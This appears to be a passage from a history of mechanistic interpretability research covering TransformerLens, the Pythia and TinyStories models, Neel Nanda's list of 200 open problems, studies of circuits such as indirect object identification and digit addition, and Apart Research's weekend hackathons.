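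TransformerLens' *Getting Started* notebook lists more than 40 available models. They all share one implementation, so users can run the same analysis on a different model by changing the model's name. The notebook acknowledges that this design makes the library's code hard to read. Courses for newcomers soon taught the library.

### Which models people used

| Models | Size | Training text | Versions available |
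|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million parameters | About 22 billion tokens from the internet | Final |
| Nanda's toy language models | 12 models with one to four layers | 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code | About 200 each |
| Pythia | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | About 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text | 154 each |
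| TinyStories | 1 to 33 million parameters | Short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Final |

GPT-2 small was the usual choice for studying a finished model because so much was already known about it. Nanda's toy models suited people who wanted to read the weights directly. Some have only attention layers, some add ordinary MLP layers, and some add MLP layers that use SoLU, an activation function Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Models with the same number of layers started from the same random weights and saw the data in the same order, so differences between them are easier to attribute to their design.

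EleutherAI, the open-source research group, released the Pythia suite. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Pythia* as the only public suite at the time to combine a wide range of model sizes, a fixed order of training data and public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained each of the eight sizes twice, once on the full Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model is very similar to GPT-2 small. Both have 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and about 85 million parameters outside their vocabulary tables.

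In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) of Microsoft Research tested how small a model could be and still write coherent English. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for stories that a three-year-old would understand. To keep the stories varied, each had to use a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words. A model with 28 million parameters often wrote a better ending to a child's story than the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion. On one story, GPT-4 gave the 28-million-parameter model's ending 9 out of 10 for consistency and a 1-million-parameter model's ending 2.

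Eldan and Li also found these models "substantially more interpretable" than larger ones. The small models' attention patterns were clear, and many of their neurons responded to words with a common role in the story. The evidence comes mostly from looking at examples, and the models only had to write in a toddler's vocabulary. It does not show that the same mechanisms handle ordinary text.

### What it cost

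The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, which take about 0.5 GB at standard precision (4 bytes each). The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, which take about 24 GB at half precision (2 bytes each). At standard precision they would take 48 GB, too much for any one of the 40 GB A100 graphics cards on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models.

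Saving a model's internal values also takes memory. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and accepts up to 1,024 tokens. Saving the attention patterns for one text of that length takes 144 × 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 bytes, or 0.6 GB, which is more than the model itself. TransformerLens therefore lets users save only selected values and stop a run early.

Running the small models cost almost nothing. The published copy of the notebook ran without a graphics card. Large models were harder to use, even for people who had the hardware, because the library could not yet split a model across several cards. Nanda considered splitting desirable for models above about 7 billion parameters.

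Training is far more expensive, and EleutherAI covered the cost with computing power donated by Stability AI. Biderman and colleagues recorded the hours of A100 GPU time used to train each model size. They also estimated that training 25 copies of the suite from different random starting points would cost about $10 million. Together, these figures imply a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, depending on whether the estimate covers one or both versions of each model. The prices below use that range.

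| Pythia model | Memory at 2 bytes per parameter | A100-hours to train once | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.14 GB | 510 | $750 to $1,500 |
| 160 million | 0.32 GB | 1,030 | $1,500 to $3,000 |
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 4,830 | $7,000 to $14,000 |
| 2.8 billion | 5.6 GB | 14,240 | $21,000 to $42,000 |
| 12 billion | 24 GB | 72,300 | $110,000 to $210,000 |

The team trained everything twice, the second time with more consistent settings. Both rounds together took 544,280 A100-hours, or roughly $0.8 to $1.6 million at the same prices. Anyone could then download the results for free. An individual could afford to train a TinyStories model, which generally took less than a day on one graphics card, and the modular addition network was even smaller.

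### Neuroscope

Some projects did not require running a model. For his website Neuroscope, Nanda ran several language models over large amounts of text and recorded the passages that most activated each neuron. Each neuron has a page where visitors can read these passages and guess what they have in common. For instance, neuron 456 in his one-layer SoLU model responds to "the" after "love", apparently in comments on craft blogs.

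The strongest examples show little about the neuron's weaker responses, which may have nothing to do with the guessed pattern. They also depend on the text collection. One neuron in BERT, an older language model from Google, seemed to respond to song lyrics in one collection and historical events in another. A careful visitor would therefore test the guess by running the model on new sentences, including some that should not activate the neuron if the guess is right.

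Other people automated the task of guessing what a neuron does. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes using GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, and calls the results imperfect. Neuronpedia, a website that started with data from Neuroscope and OpenAI, later turned to the features found by sparse autoencoders. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reports that the site runs models on its own servers so that visitors can test a feature on new text, because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead.

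### What checkpoints and matched sizes add

Checkpoints saved during training let researchers find out when a behaviour appears and which components are already in place by then. The finished model alone does not contain this history. Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint with one thing changed. Biderman and colleagues did this to study gender bias, repeating the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On a test that links pronouns to occupations, the models became less stereotyped at every size tested, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model began to favour the opposite of the stereotype.

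Because the data order was fixed, the team could also test whether models memorise more of what they see late in training, as several members had expected. The number of memorised passages was about the same throughout, so moving sensitive text to the beginning or end would not protect it. Researchers at Conjecture used the checkpoints for a broader survey in *Basic facts about language models during training*, a forum post on how the weights, activations and gradients of whole models change over time.

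The Pythia suite includes models of different sizes trained on the same data, so researchers can study the effect of size without the differences in training text and other factors that complicate comparisons between laboratories' models. But each model in the original suite comes from a single training run, so a difference between two sizes could be partly chance. A Stanford group had already addressed this problem for GPT-2 by training the small and medium sizes from five random starting points each and saving 600 checkpoints per model. PolyPythias, released in 2025, added 45 Pythia runs with different random starting points, at sizes up to 410 million parameters.

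### Following one behaviour through training

In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), Tejas Dahiya of the University of Chicago and independent researcher Cole Blondin used Pythia to track performance on the indirect object task from the start of training. They measured how often a model scored the right name above the repeated one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

The models got worse at choosing the right name before they got better. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, although it was steadily improving at predicting text in general. Later it chose the right name almost every time. The 410-million and 1-billion models had the same dip, as did all nine PolyPythias runs that the pair examined, so the dip was not peculiar to one run.

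To find the cause, they replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, the second "John" in Wang's example. They did this across several layers, using values either from a sentence with a different name in that place or from random noise:

| 160-million-parameter Pythia | Logit difference at step 2,000 | Logit difference at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −0.75 | +3.79 |
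| Values from a sentence with a different name | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random values | +0.17 | −0.34 |

Early in training, the information at the second "John" makes the model more likely to repeat the name. By the end, the model depends on that information to avoid repeating it. Replacing the information with random values has nearly the same effect as replacing it with values from a real sentence, so the effect comes from losing the original information, not from inserting another name.

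Dahiya and Blondin then looked for heads that caused the early mistake. They chose heads using one set of sentences and tested them on another, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences without a repeated name. This improved the logit difference at all three model sizes. When they changed the first mention of the name, which these heads attend to, the heads promoted the new name, which is good evidence that they copy names. On a stricter measure that also compares the right name with an unrelated one, the improvement was statistically clear for the two smaller models but not for the 1-billion-parameter model.

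The head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160-million-parameter model was barely working at step 2,000, giving less than 1% of its attention to the second mention. In each model, the two researchers copied the corresponding head's mature weights into the early checkpoint. This change alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brings. The ability to copy names therefore seems to develop before the means of suppressing that copying, though other components must also contribute to the improvement. Finding this required checkpoints from partway through training, and GPT-2 small was released only as a single version.

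### Do small models mislead?

People who worry about advanced AI want to understand large models, which may not share the mechanisms found in small ones. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Michael Hanna had previously studied the greater-than circuit at REMIX. The team searched for circuits at each checkpoint with a fast approximation to patching, and accepted the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

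The method for picking the right name carried over well across model sizes. Name-mover heads appeared at every size after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, around the time the models learned the task. The individual heads involved sometimes changed later, but the overall procedure stayed much the same. Larger models used more components. These results are encouraging for work on small models, but the team chose simple tasks that even small models can learn, and did not search for circuits in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because of the compute required.

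How often a number appeared in the training data affected multiplication accuracy much more in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. Biderman and colleagues asked the models multiplication questions and compared accuracy on the most and least common numbers. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the end of training was 3 percentage points for the 160-million-parameter model and 12 for the 1-billion-parameter model, but 67 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 62 for the largest. Someone with access only to the smaller models would have concluded that frequency hardly mattered, because those models could hardly multiply even with common numbers.

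Results can differ between model families as well as between sizes. Tigges and colleagues found heads in Pythia of the same general type as GPT-2 small's negative name movers, but the Pythia heads help with the task because they suppress the repeated name instead of the correct one. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small has good reason to look for something similar in other models, but still has to check what each part does there. Small models also can't provide a starting circuit for abilities they lack.

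### Tools and models in 2025 and 2026

Development of TransformerLens continued after its author stopped working on it day to day. The project lists Joseph Bloom as a later maintainer, and by mid-2026 the library could load more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. Neuronpedia also expanded and now offers one tool for tracing circuits and another for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal features. One of its automated methods, *np_max-act*, shows a language model the texts and tokens that most activate a feature and asks for a short explanation.

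The older small models remain in use alongside newer ones. Dahiya and Blondin also checked their result on two of Stanford's GPT-2 runs and on OLMo, a newer family of open models, and found related reversals in both. Pythia's checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps after early training, were too far apart to show exactly when the dip began and ended. According to *pythia 160m seed42 dense*, the solution was to train another 160-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps and save it every 50 steps through the critical period. At EleutherAI's training speed and the prices estimated above, that run would take about 72 A100-hours and cost between $100 and $220.

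## A public list of 200 open problems

Newcomers had free software and small models to work with, but they still had to find a research question. In December 2022, Nanda began posting *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The series has a guide to getting started, an introduction and nine posts of problems, one for each area of the field. He wrote it mainly for newcomers and focused on problems he thought they could most easily make progress on, so he left out many important but less concrete questions.

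Nanda graded each problem and described the grades as rough guesses. A beginner who has learned the basics should need between a few days and two weeks for an A problem. A B problem also suits beginners but needs several weeks or more. C problems are harder or less clearly defined, and could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems are ambitious ideas that someone would first have to turn into a project.

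Many entries contain several questions. A volunteer called Kunvar made a searchable version of the list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which splits the entries into 339 rows. Where Nanda gave a range of difficulty grades, this version usually shows the easier one.

| Category | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Circuits in real language models | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 38 |
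| Algorithmic problems | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 33 |
| Superposition | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 45 |
| Training dynamics | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 | 38 |
| Techniques, tools and automation | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 | 59 |
| Image models | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Features that language models learn | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 63 |
| All | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 | 339 |

One of the A problems in Kunvar's table is "Understand IOI in the Stanford mistral models. Does the same circuit arise?" IOI is the indirect object identification task, and the Stanford models are retrained copies of GPT-2. According to the entry, Redwood's code should work almost unchanged, so a beginner knows where to start. One of the C problems is "Can we predict when grokking will happen?" It has no such starting point, and Nanda's own grokking study had left the question open.

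### What a scoped problem supplies

A supervisor usually picks a student's first question, judges whether it is small enough and suggests what to try first. Nanda's posts did some of this for people who had no supervisor. Each post explains why the area matters, lists useful resources and warns of common mistakes. For the algorithmic problems, he advised readers to work out how they would set the weights by hand, and to check that a smaller model could not do the task before analysing a larger one. He also warned that the Fourier methods from his modular addition study would probably not carry over.

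Readers could look up terms in his glossary, run their experiments in TransformerLens, and ask questions on two Discord servers, one for mechanistic interpretability and one for EleutherAI. Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, added a shared spreadsheet in March 2023. In *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, he explains that he wanted to sort the problems by difficulty, help people find collaborators, and help them avoid repeating each other's work.

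Nobody was obliged to check a newcomer's results, and beginners can easily convince themselves of a wrong explanation. Nanda acknowledged that research is especially hard to learn without a mentor and that he could take on only a few people. He suggested writing to junior researchers such as PhD students. He also told readers to count a failed project as a success if they had learned a lot from it, a benefit that can't be measured by counting published results.

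### Adding numbers from left to right

Problem 3.8, graded B, is to reverse-engineer a small transformer that does five-digit addition or subtraction. Philip Quirke worked on addition at a weekend research contest in 2023. His entry, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, breaks the task into small steps and predicts the order in which a network would learn them. He ran no experiments for it, citing the short time and his limited knowledge of neural networks and TransformerLens.

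He then did the experiments with Fazl Barez of Oxford and Apart Research, the contest's organiser. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analysed a transformer with one layer and three attention heads. The experiments ran in an online notebook on a single modest graphics card, and each took a few minutes. The network was trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have memorised the answers.

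People add from the units upwards so that they can carry as they go. The network has to write the highest digit first, so it must work out each carry in advance. Let sᵢ be the sum of the two digits in column i, counting from the right. According to Quirke and Barez, the network calculates

answer digit i = (sᵢ + c) mod 10

where c is 1 if sᵢ₋₁ is at least 10, or if sᵢ₋₁ is exactly 9 and sᵢ₋₂ is at least 10. Otherwise c is 0. One head supplies sᵢ mod 10, another reports whether the next column to the right makes a carry or sums to 9, and the third reports whether the column after that makes a carry. The MLP layer combines the three reports. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggested that the layer has memorised the answer to each, but they did not test this.

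The rule looks only two columns to the right, so it fails when a carry has to pass through two or more columns that sum to 9. For 445 + 555, it gives 0000 instead of 1000:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Carry added by the rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit from the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed that the network had a high loss on such sums. Ablation also supported the division of labour between the heads. On questions with no carries, replacing the digit-adding head's output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08.

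They reported a final loss of 0.009 for five-digit addition but no accuracy. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) puts the one-layer network's accuracy at 99%. This is some further evidence for the rule, which would get about 98.7% of random five-digit sums right, since a carry has to pass two 9s in only about 1.35% of them. The later paper describes the network as unable to carry past even one 9, which would mean an accuracy of roughly 83%, so the original description fits the 99% figure better.

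The follow-up solved the problem of long carries by training two- and three-layer networks on extra examples that contained them. In these networks, a column that sums to 9 stays undecided until the columns to its right determine whether it receives a carry. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are both undecided, and the units produce a carry that passes through them to the thousands. Of 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions, and most took less than an hour to train on one graphics card. Quirke and colleagues found the same basic steps in all 27 of the accurate networks that could add. In one five-digit network, they kept the 48 of 152 components that their explanation needed and replaced the others with their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48. With a harsher replacement it retained 62%, and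 the explanation of subtraction did less well.

The addition project is the kind of work Nanda hoped to encourage, but there is no evidence that his list prompted it. Quirke took his question from the results on five-digit addition in Nanda's grokking paper and the 2022 forum post. Quirke and Barez cite both and thank the contest's organiser, but do not cite the list.

### When other components make up for a missing head

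Several problems on the list concern the backup heads in the indirect object circuit, which take over when a researcher removes the name movers. Problem 2.24 is to find out when this happens and whether dropout causes it. Problem 2.25 is to check GPT-Neo, which was trained without dropout.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied a different model, with 7 billion parameters, that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Later layers still compensated, so dropout is not necessary for the effect.

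To measure the compensation, they compared a component's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with how much that logit fell when the component was removed. If nothing else changed, the two would be equal, so any shortfall in the drop is self-repair. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, these changes explained 92% of the variation in how the model responded to the removal.

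Much of the repair came from late MLP layers, which normally push down the leading answer and pushed less when an attention layer stopped promoting it. At layer 23, this change accounted for almost all of the repair. Some later attention layers also increased their contribution, like the replacement heads that the name Hydra suggests. McGrath and colleagues had started out trying to automate ablation. In their acknowledgements, they thank Nanda for discussions but do not mention the list.

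In the next study, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model calculates its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head scales up the rest by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79. The logit has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated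 that LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they warned against treating the figure as precise.

A few neurons often provided much of the remaining compensation for a removed head. When one head of Llama-7B was removed, the neuron that contributed most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

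These findings cover several questions on the list. Problem 2.23 concerns what name movers and their backups do outside the indirect object task. Rushing and Nanda report that on general text the backups sometimes move names even when the main heads have not been removed, so the two groups are less distinct than their labels suggest. Nanda had also wondered whether induction heads have backups. Rushing and Nanda's impression was that these heads do not, but they offered only anecdotal evidence. They present their paper as a continuation of earlier research on self-repair, including work by Wang's and McGrath's teams, and not as an answer to a listed problem.

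Partial repair causes limited practical problems for researchers looking for circuits. They mainly need to know whether a component matters, and an important head usually still has a visible effect. Rushing and Nanda thought, however, that borderline heads could be misclassified.

### How many problems people attempted

No one seems to have published a full count of the problems people solved or abandoned. The nearest substitute is Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which has one column for finished work and another for people who plan to try a problem. In a 2025 copy, 16 of the first 91 problems list existing work, eight more have only a sign-up, and the other 67 have neither.

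| Category | Problems counted | Some work listed | Sign-up only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 6 | 5 |
| Algorithmic problems | 30 | 10 | 2 |

The algorithmic problems attracted the most recorded work, although Nanda had said he was less excited about them than about some other categories. Five of the seven he recommended to beginners have a link beside them, though one of those links seems to belong to a different problem. This fits the idea that people without supervisors choose tasks with a clear answer and a model they can train themselves. Much of the recorded effort therefore went into the kind of toy problem that Nanda soon considered largely exhausted.

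The spreadsheet can overstate or understate progress on a problem, so it is an unreliable guide. Its entries include papers, class projects and code with no write-up. It lists Quirke's addition write-up correctly under problem 3.8, but also under problem 2.37, which is about how larger language models add. The write-up covers a tiny network trained only on sums, which cannot answer that question. Quirke and colleagues point to later research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, combined memorised sums with rough estimates of size. The entries for problems 2.24 and 2.25 are blank, despite the work on self-repair. There is no column for abandoned projects, so a 2023 sign-up with nothing beside it could mean that the person gave up or never reported back.

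### After the list went out of date

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the introduction. He called the series "fairly out of date" and no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He said it lacked sparse autoencoders, for example, which he considered one of the more interesting areas by then. He hoped to write a second version one day.

The omission particularly affected the easiest problems. Of the 64 rows graded A, 25 are in the category on learned features, and most of those involve examining individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers another unit to examine. People still kept using the list, and Bailey's spreadsheet has at least three sign-ups from 2025. Some of the questions also remain current. Problem 5.26, graded A, involves looking for sudden changes as a model learns the indirect object task, and Dahiya and Blondin's 2026 study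 of the Pythia models addresses much the same question.

The closest thing to a successor is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which combines the views of 29 researchers, including Nanda, from companies, universities and non-profit groups. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The review is mainly useful to people deciding what the field should do next, a different readership from the list's. It arranges its problems by method and purpose instead of difficulty, and covers how to break a network into parts, how to use the results to monitor or control AI systems, and how they might inform policy.

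In their review, Sharkey and colleagues also argue that neurons and attention heads, where many of Nanda's beginner problems start, are poor units for explaining a network because each can do several unrelated jobs. Someone who spends two weeks on one neuron may therefore describe it accurately without learning much about the model.

A newcomer with one graphics card could still work on parts of the 2025 agenda. Small networks with known mechanisms are useful for testing whether an interpretability method finds the right answer, and the theory behind methods for splitting up a network needs mathematics more than computing power. Monitoring a deployed AI system or predicting what a large model will learn is much less accessible. Even for the more accessible topics, readers have to turn a research direction into a project themselves, which Nanda had tried to do for them.

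Small, ready-made problems are still available elsewhere. David Bau of Northeastern University, one of the review's 29 authors, runs the Bau Lab, which published a puzzle in 2026 with two small trained transformers and a free starter notebook. The easier model has one attention layer and a separate token for each number from 0 to 9. The harder one has two layers and splits numbers up to 99 into two digits. Entrants work out each model's algorithm and submit a notebook with their findings.

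## Weekend hackathons

Nanda's list gave newcomers questions to work on, but they still had to find time, a partner and someone to look at the results. From November 2022, Apart Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, offered help with all three through weekend research contests called Alignment Jams. It collected the entries on itch.io, a site for independent video games and game-making contests, or game jams.

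### How a weekend worked

The first interpretability hackathon, the Alignment Jam, ran for 48 hours from 11 to 13 November 2022. Nanda opened it with a talk on using EasyTransformer, the forerunner of TransformerLens. Participants worked online or at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta, alone or in teams of up to six. Apart supplied starter code and project ideas, and welcomed people who couldn't program. Each team submitted a short report.

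The entrants then rated one another's projects, and each had to rate five assigned ones before choosing others. The criteria were relevance to AI safety (which counted double), value to interpretability, novelty, generality and reproducibility. Nanda and Esben Kran, Apart's director, made the final choice of winners.

The Alignment Jam in January 2023 followed much the same plan. It had 11 sites, and Nanda made the final decisions. Its page referred entrants to his list of 200 open problems. Each of the two contests awarded $2,200 in prizes.

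*Results from the interpretability hackathon*, Apart Research's post after the November event, reports 147 sign-ups, about twice the number of people who submitted work. Apart also ran a contest on testing AI systems that December. The totals in the last two rows come from its later funding appeals and may count repeat participants more than once.

| Event | Participants | Entries |
|---|---|---|
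| Interpretability, November 2022 | about 70 | 25 |
| AI testing, December 2022 | 34 | 11 |
| Mechanistic interpretability, January 2023 | not given | 15 |
| All events to about the end of 2023 | 1,248 | 209 |
| All events to November 2025 | over 5,000 | 485 |

Apart held additional interpretability weekend hackathons after January 2023. Lausanne AI Alignment hosted a site for one of them at EPFL, a Swiss university. Separate attendance figures for these events are hard to find.

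### A neuron for "an"

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, who won in January, asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The right article depends on the next word, but the model produces one token at a time, so it has to produce the article first. They entered their work as *We Discovered An Neuron* and extended it after the weekend.

They needed a text that made the model write "an", which was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on GPT-2 small and moved to GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers. The text that worked describes picking a pear from a pear tree and then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. The search then had three steps:

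1. Miller and Neo converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, as though the model ended there. The lead of "an" over "a" jumped after the MLP in layer 31, counting from zero.
2. They changed "apple" to "lemon", which makes "a" the right answer, and used activation patching to copy each layer's output from the apple run into the lemon run. The MLP in layer 31 stood out again. So did the one in layer 0, which matters for almost everything GPT-2 does.
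3. They patched each neuron in layer 31 separately. This is possible because neurons in the same MLP layer don't feed into one another.

Copying in neuron 892 alone closed 50% of the gap in logit difference between the two runs. Copying in the whole MLP layer closed 49%, so the effects of its other neurons roughly cancelled out. The neuron's output weights align much more closely with the model's vector for "an" than with those for tokens such as "any" or "had", so the neuron raises the logit for "an" when it is active.

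To check the result on more than a single text, Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The trend was noisy, perhaps because other neurons also promote "an". The model was also poor at predicting "an", making it the top prediction only about 1,500 times although the word occurred about 12,000 times. The neuron's activation therefore matches the model's predictions of "an" much better than it matches where "an" occurs in the text.

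They also searched for neurons tied to other words. Their candidate for "though" promoted both "though" and "however". In a stricter search, they looked for neurons and tokens that matched each other far better than they matched anything else, and the top five pairs all showed strong correlations.

None of this explains what activates the neuron. Some earlier part of the model must supply the information that the next word is likely to begin with a vowel sound. Patching suggested that attention in layer 26 brings information about "apple" to the end of the text, but Miller and Neo mostly did not study attention. They acknowledged that they had not fully answered their question.

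*Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits & interpretability web apps*, Apart's post about the January results, includes Nanda's comments on the winners. He had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to single neurons before, and was surprised that it worked. He found the patching convincing but the rest of the original entry weaker. For example, the pair had reversed the sign of the neuron's activation and wrongly called this ablation. They followed his suggestion to turn the project into a blog post with a public notebook.

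### A circuit for "he" and "she"

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer, also among the January winners, looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that predict the right pronoun. Given "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the model should continue with "he".

They used ACDC, a program that automates much of the patching that Wang's team had done by hand. As Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the program treats the model as a graph and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the value passing through with the value from a second text. If the model's predictions barely change, it deletes the connection. The user sets the threshold for what counts as a small change. A low threshold leaves a large, cluttered circuit, while a high one removes parts that matter. For this task, the second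 text used "That person" instead of the name, so the model could not infer a gender.

Conmy and colleagues applied the program to 100 examples from the pronoun project and described three steps:

1. At the name, head 0.4 and the first MLP layer process the name, and MLP layers 3 and 5 also matter there.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name and bring over information about it, which passes through MLP layer 7.
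3. At the end of the sentence, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and promote the right pronoun.

The MLP layers matter more here than in the indirect object circuit, and the last two have the largest direct effect on the output. The word "is" plays a surprising role, since it has nothing to do with gender. Conmy and colleagues call this early evidence that models collect information at intermediate tokens, a pattern that other researchers described later that year. Mathwin's team checked the heads' attention in ordinary runs and used path patching to test the route through "is".

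One version of the circuit achieved 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of its head-and-token pairs. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, because most tokens in the sentence probably don't matter. He would also have replaced "That person" in the second text with a name of the opposite gender. With "That person", the search also picks up parts of the model that detect a name or determine that a pronoun should come next, so the circuit is not specific to gender.

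Mathwin and Corlouer called the circuit preliminary and said the algorithm behind it needed more work. They also reported that the choice of threshold made a large difference. They found a smaller circuit, and another that outperformed the full model. The smaller version of the indirect object circuit had already shown that a circuit with a higher score is not necessarily a better explanation.

ACDC can also miss backup routes. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output, and ACDC found only one. The pronoun circuit could also be missing backup routes.

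In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small stereotypes professions, for example by continuing "The nurse said that" with "she". ACDC and two other methods for finding the components responsible agreed on five of the top ten attention heads. Most of the heads the methods found were in the final layers, whereas earlier research using different sentences had pointed to the middle layers, so the results may depend on the sentences used.

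### From a weekend entry to a paper

Alex Foote, a winner in November, wanted to make it easier to see what a neuron responds to. His program took a text that strongly activated the neuron and removed words until it reached the shortest string with a similar effect. It then replaced each word with likely substitutes to test which ones kept the neuron active. Nanda liked the idea but pointed out a basic mistake. In a model like GPT-2, a neuron's activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so changing later words doesn't affect it.

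Apart Research then supported the project, which was published at ICLR 2023 with Foote as lead author. In the same funding request, Apart lists its ICLR work that year under workshop tracks, which are usually easier to get into than the main conference. Apart's fellowship offered selected teams three to six months of online mentoring and project management, with deadlines and internal review. Quirke also went through the fellowship after his hackathon entry on addition. He had started as an IT professional with no AI experience, and by late 2025 he had produced five papers and won $90,000 in grants.

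Few hackathon entries led to published papers. Around the start of 2024, Apart Research had received 209 projects and taken on 24 fellows, ten of whom had finished their research. It reported three accepted publications and five more under review. By November 2025, it counted 485 reports and 22 peer-reviewed publications. Even if every publication had begun as a weekend entry, that would be about one for every 22 reports, though the count excludes papers that people finished without Apart's help.

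Nobody seems to have independently tracked how many participants stayed in research. Apart counts 30 placements in jobs or research positions among more than 5,000 participants, or about 0.6%. The true share may be higher, because Apart says it kept limited data on people at local sites, where organisers have reported further career changes. But some of these people would probably have entered the field anyway.

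In a survey after the November 2022 event, respondents' average estimate of their chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. Only 28 people answered, and intentions stated just after a hackathon are weak evidence of what people will do a year later. Some winners did stay in the field. Mathwin joined MATS, and Neo worked with Quirke and Barez on addition before becoming a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute.

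### What a weekend can and can't do

The format's main advantage is that it takes little of participants' time. Someone with a job can find out in two days whether they like the work, and finish with something to show for it. Longer events require more time and have to turn people away. EleutherAI received over 500 applications for a summer research event and accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end. That is good retention, but these participants had been selected.

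Hackathon entries received little checking. In November, Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* recorded 217 ratings for 25 entries, or nearly nine each. In January, the ranking of Poupart's entry, *Iterative summarization interpretability*, was based on only two ratings. *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kran's own team, came first for novelty and AI safety on four ratings, though Nanda did not pick it as a winner. Nanda's comments were a better check, and they identified problems even in the winning entries. Michelle Lo's project used GPT-3 to describe neurons automatically, and Nanda pointed out that its description of one neuron missed the neuron's response to the "1" in "Page: 1" in a specific kind of document.

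The two-day limit also favours easy targets. Predicting a pronoun or an article is a task with a one-word answer, and the methods for studying such tasks already existed. Another November winner extended the work on backup heads in the indirect object circuit and found that these heads have backups of their own. These projects face the same streetlight objection as REMIX, and participants had even less time to try harder problems.

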